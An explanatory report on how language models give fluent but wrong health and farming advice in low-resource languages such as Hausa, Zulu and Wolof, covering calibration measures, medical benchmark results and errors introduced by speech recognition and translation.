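# Confident AI errors in low-resource languages: health, farming and legal advice

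## What is a confident error, and what makes a language low-resource?

Large language models are programs that write answers to questions after being trained on large amounts of text. Chatbots built on them now answer questions about health, farming and law in many languages, including some that make up very little of the training text. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence, measured or expressed, so nothing warns the person who asked or the organisation running the service.

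A tuberculosis patient in northern Nigeria who feels well after two months of treatment might ask a chatbot in Hausa whether it is all right to stop. The correct answer is no. The standard course lasts six months, with four drugs for the first two months and two for the remaining four. Stopping early is a main cause of resistance to rifampicin, one of the two drugs used throughout. If the chatbot replies in fluent Hausa that the patient may stop, that is a confident error, and the patient would need to know the correct answer already to recognize it.

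Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, put this question and eleven others on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models, in English and in Hausa. Five were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. The sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which the team used over the internet. Two fluent Hausa speakers graded the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer down to −1 for an actively harmful one. Agreeing that the tuberculosis patient may stop counted as harmful. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. The study is small (128 answers, graders without clinical training, a single frontier model), so only the pooled averages deserve much weight.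 They do show that the same model can be competent in English and unsafe in Hausa, and that Hausa itself does not prevent a model from answering well.

Real users also receive errors of this kind. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In one, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. The paper does not split its results by language, so the case is evidence of the harm but not of a gap between languages.

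Gabriel and colleagues defined the Dangerous Confidence Rate as the share of answers that are unhedged, confident and clinically wrong. They measured these answers separately because many other failures are useless to the patient but easy to notice. In the Hausa test, one small medical model returned nothing for most questions, and a small general-purpose model answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. The term "confident error" is a little wider than their measure, since it also covers a wrong answer to which the software attaches a high confidence score that the user never sees.

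### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or test data, however many people speak it. The usual way to grade languages comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), who sorted 2,485 languages into six classes in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, based on how much unlabeled and labeled data each had. They measured unlabeled data, which is plain text, by the number of Wikipedia pages. They measured labeled data, which people have annotated for a particular task, by the number of datasets in two large research catalogues.

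| Class | Nickname | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labeled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labeled datasets | Zulu, Swahili, Amharic | 19 | 0.3 billion |
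| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labeled data | Indonesian, Bengali, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Much plain text, less labeled data than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | Large amounts of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 to 2 together have about 2.3 billion speakers, nearly as many as the seven languages at the top. So a low-resource language can have many speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch and Somali. Dutch had less than twice as many native speakers as Somali (about 29 million against 18 million) but more than 360 times as many Wikipedia articles (2 million against 5,500). The two catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali.

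Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, found a moderate correlation (0.56) between the economic output of a language's speakers and the number of Wikipedia articles in it. They also criticised the six classes for depending too much on which catalogues are counted. When they added the datasets on Hugging Face, a free public repository, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards, and Azerbaijani moved from class 1 to class 4. The classes also group very different languages together. Gujarati, with 56 million native speakers, and Gorontalo, with 1 million, were both in class 1, although Google Translate, Facebook and the main multilingual models of the time covered Gujarati but not Gorontalo.

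Researchers still use the classes, usually after merging them into two groups. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat classes 4 and 5 as higher-resource and classes 2 and 3 as lower-resource in *HealMed*, a medical test set in nine languages. That puts Thai in the same group as Swahili and Zulu, although the models they tested handled Thai about as well as Japanese. A class describes the data that existed at the time of the count. A low class is a reason to expect problems, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model in the language.

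The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), from the African language research community Masakhane, gives a newer and more specific grading for Africa. It starts with the large text collections that developers use to train models. Wikipedia is active in 341 languages, 53 of them African. Those 53 together have less than 5% of all articles, compared with 4.6% for German alone and just over 10% for English. In FineWeb2, a collection of more than 4 billion web documents in languages other than English, 13.3% of the documents are in Russian, about 7% are in French, and less than 0.5% are in all African languages combined.

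They then sorted the languages into four categories, using each language's share of FineWeb2, the quality of Gemini's translations into it, its number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy.

- **Fully ready** (15 languages), among them Hausa, Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Yoruba, Igbo, Somali and Nigerian Pidgin.
- **Mostly ready** (10), among them Xhosa, Tswana, Twi, Bemba and West Central Oromo.
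- **Emerging** (33 entries, with Kanuri and Tamasheq each listed twice because people write them in two scripts), among them Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala, Ganda, Luo and Kikuyu.
- **Foundational support needed**, which takes in every African language outside FLORES-200, a translation test set for 200 languages. Nigerian Pidgin is the one exception.

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so nearly all of them fall into the last category. Azime and colleagues were choosing languages for future AI safety tests, and they call a language "fully ready" when it has enough data and support to make such a test worth building. A chatbot may still be unsafe to launch in a fully ready language. Hausa and Zulu are both on the fully ready list, and Zulu is the language in which the models in *HealMed* lost the most accuracy. The policy criterion also has little to do with model quality. Only 12 of Africa's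 54 countries had a national AI policy.

### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, for example, about four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the Final Layer*). A model with low accuracy can still be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low. For a service that gives advice, this is much better than low accuracy with poor calibration, because the service can act on low confidence.

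The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence.

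| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, or 16%. The chatbot made 38 errors. It made 18 of them with 90% confidence, and these are the confident errors. Its confidence in the other 20 was low enough to warn anyone who checked it.

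ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because the formula takes the absolute size of each gap. If 28 of the 40 answers in the second row had been right, the model would have been underconfident there by 10 points and the ECE would still be 0.16. This matters in practice because Zhou and colleagues found one model, LLaMA3, that was poorly calibrated outside English because its confidence was too low. ECE can also change with the number of groups. Zhou and colleagues use 10, while *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 15, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

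A second measure, AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 100% is perfect separation, and 50% is no better than guessing. The example has 62 right and 38 wrong answers, which make 2,356 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 840 pairs, and 1,156 are ties, so the AUROC is (840 + 578) / 2,356, or about 60%.

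A chatbot can score perfectly on ECE and no better than chance on AUROC. If the same chatbot attached a confidence of 62% to every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 62% of its answers are right. But its AUROC would be 50%, because identical confidence scores can't help anyone find the errors. A service needs confidence scores that match how often the answers are right and that are lower for answers more likely to be wrong.

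The ordering matters for abstention, which means declining to answer because the answer is too likely to be wrong. Under the usual rule, as Du and colleagues describe it, the system accepts an answer if its confidence reaches a set threshold, and otherwise abstains or escalates, for instance by passing the question to a stronger model. With a threshold of 80%, the chatbot in the example would send out 60 answers and hold back 40. That would stop 20 errors but also withhold 20 right answers, and the 18 confident errors would still go out. No threshold below 90% would catch them, and one above 90% would hold back every answer. The threshold also has to fit the language, because Du and colleagues found that confidence outside English fell only about half as much as accuracy.

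Models rarely decline to answer unless prompted to. Chen and colleagues counted how often four commercial models outright refused to answer open-ended medical questions. GPT-4o refused most often, but it declined only 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Gemini-3-Flash declined none in any language. *Sunflower* (2025) reports that volunteers who tried out a model for Ugandan languages found it would try to answer even questions about things that do not exist.

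### Three things called confidence

So far, "confidence" has meant a number attached to an answer. But people who write about chatbots use the word in at least three senses, and what is true of confidence in one sense may be false in another.

Confidence can mean the probability that a model assigns to its answer. A model produces text by computing probabilities for what comes next, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can measure the probability of each option. Zhou and colleagues and Du and colleagues both define confidence as the probability of the option the model picks. Free-form answers, which are what chatbots mostly write, have no single equivalent number. Zhou and colleagues call estimates of confidence in open-ended answers unstable and dependent on the method.

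The second is the percentage or score that the model states when someone asks how sure it is. This is text like any other output, and the model may have learned to give high numbers. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) reports a test in which models rated how difficult texts were to read and gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. The confidence scores bunched near the top and were rarely under 7 even on Greek textbooks, where the difficulty ratings were poor. Average confidence was somewhat lower for texts in other languages than for English ones, but still high.

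The third is wording, meaning whether the answer includes a "perhaps" or a "check with a nurse", or simply tells the user what to do. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tests a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on short stories that either settle a question or leave it open. When the story settled the question, the model's wording was suitably certain more than 90% of the time in both Chinese and Italian. When the story left it open, the wording was suitably uncertain in only 64% of the Chinese cases and 44% of the Italian ones. Neither language is low-resource. For Hindi and Amharic, which have less data, *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that answers to general-knowledge questions were not hedged even as accuracy dropped.

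The three can differ for a single answer. A farmer might ask whether to spray maize today. The model gives "yes" a probability of 55%, states 90% when asked how sure it is, and writes "Yes, spray this morning." A service that reads the probability could withhold the answer, but the farmer sees only the sentence. Du and colleagues note earlier research in which stated confidence differed from what a model internally "knew", even on harmless questions.

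Developers can also estimate a model's confidence in other ways. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) groups the methods into four families, two of which are the probability and the stated score. The third is consistency, which means asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. The fourth is self-evaluation, in which the model judges an answer it has already given. Users normally see none of these results and can judge the model's confidence only by its tone.

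### Speech, translation and retrieval

A working service usually combines the model with other software, and each part can introduce its own errors. Speech recognition turns spoken questions into text for users who cannot read or who prefer to talk. Pivot translation turns the question into English, has the model answer in English and translates the answer back. This requires usable translation, which may not exist for the user's language. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that models translating medical conversations from Dinka and Kanuri into English often invented the content. Retrieval finds passages in a vetted collection of documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Adebesin and Tairu (2026) tested this approach in Yoruba with 460 questions and answers drawn from the labels of 92 Nigerian drugs.

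## How much accuracy is lost outside the major languages?

How much accuracy is lost depends mostly on the model. On medical questions in Zulu, five commercial models released between April 2025 and June 2026 scored 6 to 13 percentage points lower than in English. Open-weight models, most of them older, scored 21 to 51 points lower. Both ranges come from *HealMed*, the August 2026 test set introduced above. It is the most careful comparison in this section because medical experts checked every translated question.

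### Fourteen models in nine languages

*HealMed* uses 1,000 English examples from nine existing medical datasets, machine-translated into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. A medical expert fluent in English and the target language scored and corrected each translation, and a second scored it independently and checked the corrections. Of the 1,000 examples, 300 are multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams, and 400 are questions that need a written answer. The other 300 are pairs of statements, where the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Half of these pairs also allow "neither" as an answer.

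Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy on the 600 closed questions fell by 2.1 to 3.8 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 points in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. Hardly any model's loss was close to the average for Swahili or Zulu. The five commercial models lost an average of 3.7 points in Swahili and 9.4 in Zulu, while the nine open-weight models lost 21.9 and 39.7. The table gives each model's average over the six closed tests, calculated from the separate test scores.

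| Model | Released | English | Swahili | Zulu | Points lost in Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 84.2% | 82.7% | 78.6% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dec 2025 | 88.7% | 84.8% | 80.9% | 7.8 |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 87.4% | 82.3% | 77.6% | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 88.8% | 84.7% | 78.6% | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jun 2026 | 85.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 70.8% | 61.3% | 49.8% | 21.0 |
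| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 77.4% | 58.9% | 47.6% | 29.9 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | May 2025 | 76.9% | 60.7% | 41.0% | 35.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B (medical) | Dec 2024 | 80.7% | 56.9% | 43.9% | 36.8 |
| MediPhi (medical) | Feb 2025 | 65.7% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 78.6% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 42.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Apr 2025 | 67.4% | 37.0% | 17.4% | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Sep 2024 | 77.0% | 45.3% | 25.7% | 51.3 |
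| Qwen3 32B, reasoning mode | Apr 2025 | 81.8% | 65.6% | 30.3% | 51.4 |

GPT-5.4 was as accurate in Zulu as Llama 3.3 70B was in English. For a service choosing between those two, the choice of model matters as much as the language of its users. Each model answered each question only once, so models two or three points apart in the table may be equally accurate.

*HealMed* reports a milder loss when it compares average accuracy in six higher-resource languages with average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. For the commercial models, the gap was only 1.9 to 5.5 points. These averages hide most of the loss in Zulu, because Thai raises the lower-resource average while Japanese and Chinese reduce the higher-resource one. On the same grouping, no open-weight model scored above 60.0% in the lower-resource languages, while the commercial models scored between 79.0% and 84.0%.

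Some of the lowest Zulu scores are worse than guessing. On one exam dataset, Qwen2.5 72B got 7 of 75 Zulu questions right. The dataset's sample question has five options. If the others do too, guessing would get about 15 right. The prompt asked for a single letter and allowed only a very short reply, so the model probably often failed to give a valid letter. A user would notice that kind of failure, so the biggest losses in the table overstate how many plausible wrong answers these models would give.

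Medical training didn't reliably improve accuracy. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, was 6 points more accurate than the original in English but 9 points less accurate in Zulu. HuatuoGPT-o1 72B, the medical counterpart of Qwen2.5 72B, was more accurate than Qwen in both languages but still scored 37 points lower in Zulu than in English.

### Written answers and refusals

Chatbot users mostly get written answers, so the open questions are closer to real use. Ten of the models answered them, and GPT-5.5 was the model judge (a language model that scores another's answers). It compared each answer with a reference answer that the experts had checked, and gave 1 to 5 points each for completeness, agreement with the reference, medical consensus, appropriateness and safety.

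GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. All eight open-weight models scored lower in the lower-resource languages, by up to 1.38 points. Across all ten models, 10.3% of English answers scored below 3, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu.

Most of the trouble was with the language of the answers:

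| Problem found by the judge | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or misleading medical terms | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Wording or grammar that obscures the meaning | 39.6% | 52.7% |
| Wrong language, or a confusing mixture | 17.0% | 30.9% |
| Safety score of 2 or lower (possible moderate harm or worse) | 16.6% | 22.5% |

These shares mainly describe open-weight models, which were eight of the ten. They also depend on a judge that nobody checked in Swahili or Zulu. *HealMed* compared the judge's scores with medical experts' scores on 45 answers in each of Thai, Chinese and Japanese. The judge came within one point of the expert on 95.6% of the Thai answers but only 64.4% of the Japanese ones, which it scored 0.76 points lower than the expert did on average. Its Zulu scores also call for caution because it gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash higher marks in Zulu than in English, although both models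 were less accurate in Zulu on the closed questions. The best models' near-parity in written answers is encouraging, but Zulu-speaking clinicians need to confirm it.

The models rarely refused to answer, even where their accuracy was low. GPT-5.4 refused 2 of 3,600 open questions, one in Portuguese and one in Japanese, and o4-mini refused one, in Thai. GPT-4o refused most often, but still declined very few, as the previous section noted. The team counted only explicit refusals with no useful content. Still, a service can't rely on these models to refuse questions in a language they handle less well.

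### Translation errors in the tests

A model can get a Zulu question wrong because it is weak in Zulu or because the question is badly translated. To separate the two, *HealMed* tested the models on both the raw machine translations and the corrected versions. Correcting the translations changed scores on the closed questions by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, after adjusting for changes in English, and by less in every higher-resource language. Scores rose on some datasets and fell on others.

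These shifts are about as large as the commercial models' losses in Swahili, so a gap of a few points on a machine-translated test means little. The shifts are much too small to explain losses of 20 points or more.

Some of the movement is probably due to chance. The experts changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu and 1.8% in Swahili, each dataset had 75 or 150 closed questions, and the team generally used a setting that lets a model's answers vary from run to run. The corrected tests may also still contain errors. The Swahili translations were rated lowest of any language (4.50 out of 5 for accuracy), but the experts made few corrections to them.

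On the open questions, the corrected versions produced slightly lower scores in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The team suggests that the judge may give higher scores to answers that match the literal phrasing of machine translation. If so, a developer who tests a chatbot with machine-translated questions and a model judge will get slightly inflated scores.

### Small models in Hausa

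Exam questions from the United States and Spain are a poor guide to the advice a patient in northern Nigeria needs. The Hausa study by Gabriel and colleagues is much smaller than *HealMed* but closer to that patient's situation, because it grades answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. For malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, they asked what the treatment is, described an emergency, suggested a dangerous course of action and asked whether a traditional remedy is enough. They counted an answer as harmful if it recommended chloroquine for malaria, which the national guidelines prohibit.

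The five small models were MedGemma 4B, BioMistral, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They have 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the team ran them in compressed form. The sixth model was a version of Gemini. The small models' average fell to about zero in Hausa, while Gemini's stayed high. Gemma 2 9B held up best of the small models, falling from 1.83 to 0.67 on the scale from −1 to 2. Qwen2.5 7B started at the same level and fell to −0.33.

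The raters first marked 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers as harmful, and none of Gemini's in either language. The 38% is uncertain because the two raters' agreement on harm was only 0.22 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed on 22 answers, nearly all of them garbled or evasive replies to an emergency. One rater counted these as harmful because the patient would not learn to seek help, and the other did not. Gabriel and colleagues then ruled that such replies were harmful only in an emergency, and the Hausa figure dropped to 25%.

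Agreement on correctness was much better, at 0.70. The second rater scored the small models' Hausa average at 0.18 instead of −0.03, so it is unclear whether these models were harmful on average or just useless. Both raters scored them far below Gemini.

The number of confident errors is harder to determine, because Gabriel and colleagues define a Dangerous Confidence Rate but give no figure for it, and the harm rate combines fluent bad advice with garbled text. MedGemma 4B timed out on most Hausa questions, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B more often gave harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers is more dangerous for a patient than one that times out, even if both have the same accuracy score.

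Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the deficit comes from the class of model that poor regions can run, not from Hausa. Gemini's results partly support this, because they show that a model can answer these questions well in Hausa. But the small models also answered well in English, so the failure requires both a weak model and a low-resource language. Model size alone doesn't explain the deficit. In *HealMed*, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, lost 30 points in Zulu, while Gemma 3, with 27 billion, lost 21. A model's training data in each language probably matters more than its size.

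### Yoruba and Wolof

Swahili, Zulu and Hausa are among the best-resourced languages in Africa. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages, including less-resourced ones such as Yoruba and Wolof. They used full-size versions of the six closed tests that *HealMed* samples from. They ran every test five times, which makes their figures less subject to chance, but they relied on machine translation and had experts check only a sample of it.

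The table shows results for four commercial models on MedNLI, a test built from clinical notes. The model must decide whether a statement about a patient follows from the notes, contradicts them or does neither, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 80% | 66% | 54% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 89% | 79% | 68% | 52% | 22% |
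| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 67% | 62% | 59% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 68% | 57% | 58% | 35% |

In Wolof, two of the four models did no better than guessing. All four lost more accuracy from Swahili to Wolof than from English to Swahili. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, so it might have done better with more time to reason. The Masakhane readiness report puts Wolof in its "emerging" group, above the great majority of African languages, so the losses in *HealMed* are probably close to the best case for the continent.

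Open-weight models in the study also varied widely, scoring from about 15% to about 75% over all tests and languages. The best of them, gpt-oss-120B, came within 3 points of the best commercial model, so whether a model is open-weight is a poor guide to its accuracy.

Small models improved greatly when trained in the right languages. After Yang and colleagues trained MedGemma 4B on medical examples in all 12 languages, its MedNLI accuracy rose from 31% to 70% in Zulu and from 15% to 58% in Wolof, higher than any of the four commercial models in the table. But the training data included other examples from the same datasets, and accuracy in English also rose, from 72% to 89%, so the model had partly learned how to do this kind of test. They did not test the trained models on open questions, the kind a patient would ask.

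One study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in six languages on 30 open questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring rules written by physicians. The scores don't support much of a conclusion, though the study presents them as further evidence of a language gap. An AI model graded the English answers and medical experts graded the rest, and English scored lowest for both models. Among the languages graded by people, Swahili did at least as well as French, while Yoruba scored 5 to 14 points below Swahili on a 100-point scale.

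### How the loss changes with the task

For languages with plenty of data, the type of question can matter more than the language. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, asked seven models whether the evidence supported each of 1,975 health claims in 21 languages, the 20 most common on the web plus Hindi. Average accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. All the claims came from British and European registers of authorised food and health claims, so the study counted them all as true, and a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%.

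Garg and Fetzer then gave the same models 9,088 true and false public health claims from an American-centred English dataset. The best models were wrong on about 28% of these and the worst on about 44%. Accuracy in English fell far more with this change of material than it had with the change from English to Persian. A high score on simple true statements is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will reject a false cure in any language.

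*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is a test that includes false claims in African languages. Its health part has 848 claims based on 93 World Health Organization articles. People translated them into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. A model must label each claim as supported by the article, refuted by it or neither.

Over the whole dataset, which also covers culture and news, Azime and colleagues found that models could not check facts reliably in these languages. Showing a model a few worked examples raised performance by up to 43%, and training it on the task added as much as 26%. These were the largest gains, not typical ones, but they suggest that some of the deficit comes from unfamiliarity with the task. Search software also performed worse on health documents than on news or culture, which matters for any service that looks up its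 answers in a medical library.

Losses can be still larger when a model has to work with patient records. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, from May 2026, compares four clinical tasks in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. From the higher-resource languages to the lower-resource ones, the results changed as follows:

- Scores on HealthBench conversations fell from 0.374 to 0.318.
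- Accuracy in diagnosing glaucoma fell from 50.7% to 32.7%.
- The share of relevant measurements that models picked out for intensive-care patients fell from 100% to 48.5%.

Accuracy can fall modestly in conversation but severely in reading a chart, so a developer who tests only conversation would miss the severe loss. Not every model followed this pattern. Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open-weight model, declined less than the others, and its accuracy on glaucoma showed no link to a language's resources.

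Translating the material into another language before the model worked on it, then translating the result back, consistently restored performance in these tests. The researchers also tried the systems on 50 new clinical dialogues. Physicians reviewed the 150 resulting records and edited 98.7% of them. Records that passed through Thai needed more correction (an average score of 59.0%) than those that passed through English (50.7%) or stayed in Chinese (51.0%), but this difference was much smaller than the amount of correction that all the records needed.

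### Is the gap closing?

Only comparisons within a single study can safely show how much accuracy is lost. On MedNLI in Zulu, o4-mini scored 68% in the older tests by Yang and colleagues and 79% in the newer *HealMed*, although its English scores in the two studies are only 2 points apart. The studies used different samples, translations and prompts, which was enough to produce an apparent gain of 11 points in Zulu.

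Among commercial models, *HealMed* shows no steady trend. OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, scored 9.9 points lower in Zulu than in English, and its GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 5.7 points lower. Only 1 point of that narrowing came from a higher Zulu score, and the rest came from a lower English score. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the study, had the largest Zulu gap of the five. In Swahili, all five scored within about 5 points of their English results, so there was little gap left to close on tests of this kind.

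Large open-weight models have made the clearest progress. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, scored 77% on MedNLI in English and 36% in Zulu. Llama 4 Maverick, released nine months later, scored 85% and 63%, so the gap fell from 41 points to 22. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B reached 65% in Zulu, level with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. In Wolof, Llama's score rose only from 33% to 36%, and gpt-oss-120B scored 25%. These scores are all close to or below what guessing would give.

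Users get these gains only if their service switches to the newer models. Four of the five small models in the Hausa study date from 2024, and a clinic without a reliable internet connection may have nothing better to run. Newer small models can also lose much of their accuracy outside English. On the same Zulu test, gpt-oss-20B got 57% and Qwen3 8B got 20%, although both came out in 2025 and scored above 75% in English.

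The newest commercial model in these studies dates from June 2026, and most of the open-weight models date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released stronger models of both kinds, which may lose less accuracy. The studies are also all about health. A farmer's question about a local pest or a tenant's question about eviction depends on local facts that may be scarce in English too, so the medical figures may not hold for farming and law.

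## Where in a chatbot do the errors enter?

Most of the tests in the previous section used clean, written questions. Someone who phones an advice service speaks into a cheap handset, often outdoors, and several other programs process the question before it reaches the language model and the answer afterwards. Any of these programs can change the meaning, and the next one usually treats the changed version as correct.

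### One farmer's question

The Gates Foundation funded the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), in which five groups of organizations built farm advice services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Most of these services work in English internally and use translation to reach farmers in Swahili and Hindi. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* by following one question from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya. The rains are late, and she phones the service to ask in Swahili when to plant.

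Speech recognition turns her recording into Swahili text, and translation software turns the text into English. The service classifies the question as weather-dependent and about beans, and requests a forecast from an outside provider. The model finds planting advice and calendars for Kenya in the service's documents and writes an answer in English. Translation software turns the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it out 5 to 8 seconds after she asked.

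Each step could go wrong in several ways. The table gives one or two examples for each.

| Step | Possible error | Could a later step catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The text names a different crop | Only if the new question makes little sense |
| Translation into English | "Plant" becomes "harvest" | Rarely, because the model gets only the English |
| Retrieval | The forecast is for the wrong county, or the calendar for the wrong season | Yes, if the model compares the material with the question |
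| Answer | The model gives a date that is not in the calendar | Yes, if the service checks the answer against the documents |
| Translation back | "Wait for the rain" becomes "plant before the rain" | Only if the service translates the Swahili back and compares |
| Synthetic speech | The date is unintelligible | No, but the farmer may notice and ask again |

The errors at the top of the table are the hardest to catch, because each step passes on only its result. The model writes its answer from an English sentence, without the recording or the Swahili text. Extra checks would help, but they take time, and all five AIEP services struggled to keep voice responses under 5 seconds.

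Collis and colleagues describe an error of this kind in Hindi, a language that speech and translation software generally handles well. Farmers may pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum". The software transcribed this as the similar-sounding "machchharon", which the translation step turned into "mosquitoes". The service then searched for information on mosquitoes and gave an irrelevant answer.

The other case involves paddy, which people spell "dhaan" or "dhan". Google's translation software and that of Bhashini, the Indian government's language program, are among the best available for Hindi, but both treated some of these spellings as a word for money.

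A farmer who asks about mushrooms and gets an answer about mosquitoes will probably realize that something went wrong. If the software replaced one pesticide with another, the farmer would find the error much harder to notice, because the answer would still sound like a reply to the question.

### How the losses add up

Suppose each step in a service preserves the meaning of 95% of the messages it handles, and failures at different steps are independent. After five steps, about 77% of messages (0.95⁵) would still have their original meaning. The bean question goes through six steps, which would lower the figure to 74%. Without the two translations, it would go through four, and the figure would be 81%.

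Failures at different steps are unlikely to be fully independent, because an unusual dialect, for example, makes both recognition and translation harder. If each of the five steps failed on 5% of messages, the share processed without error would range from 75%, if no two steps failed on the same message, to 95%, if all five failed on the same messages. Real services probably fall in between.

Transcription errors can make a chatbot overconfident even when its model is perfectly calibrated on text. Suppose the model is 90% sure of each answer, and 90% of its answers are right for the text it receives. Suppose also that 85% of the transcripts are right, and that a wrong transcript always leads to a wrong answer. Then only 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the answers are right for the question the user asked, so the chatbot is overconfident by 13.5 percentage points. A rule that withholds answers below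 80% confidence would not catch any of these errors.

Many transcripts with errors still lead to right answers. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,001 spoken quiz questions from Telugu YouTube videos. The better of its two speech recognition systems had a word error rate of 30%, meaning that the wrong, missing and added words added up to 30% of the number of words in the correct transcript. Yet when Gemini 2.5 Flash worked from these transcripts instead of the correct text, its answers got worse on only 12% of the questions and improved on 5%.

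One wrong word can also ruin an answer. Gemini answered "fungus" when given the correct Telugu text of a question about what causes ringworm. When the speech recognition system replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, Gemini answered "heat", which someone with ringworm could easily believe.

### Speech recognition in the field

Digital Green, a nonprofit that runs FarmerChat, one of the AIEP services, has published two studies of how well software transcribes farmers' speech. The earlier one, *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026), compared ten systems on 10,934 recordings from farmers and the advisers who visit them. It then used GPT-4o to judge whether the best system's transcripts would still lead to the same advice.

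| Language | Lowest word error rate | Transcripts that would change the advice or were unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 16.2% | 36.6% |
| Telugu | 33.2% | 27.0% |
| Odia | 35.1% | 50.2% |

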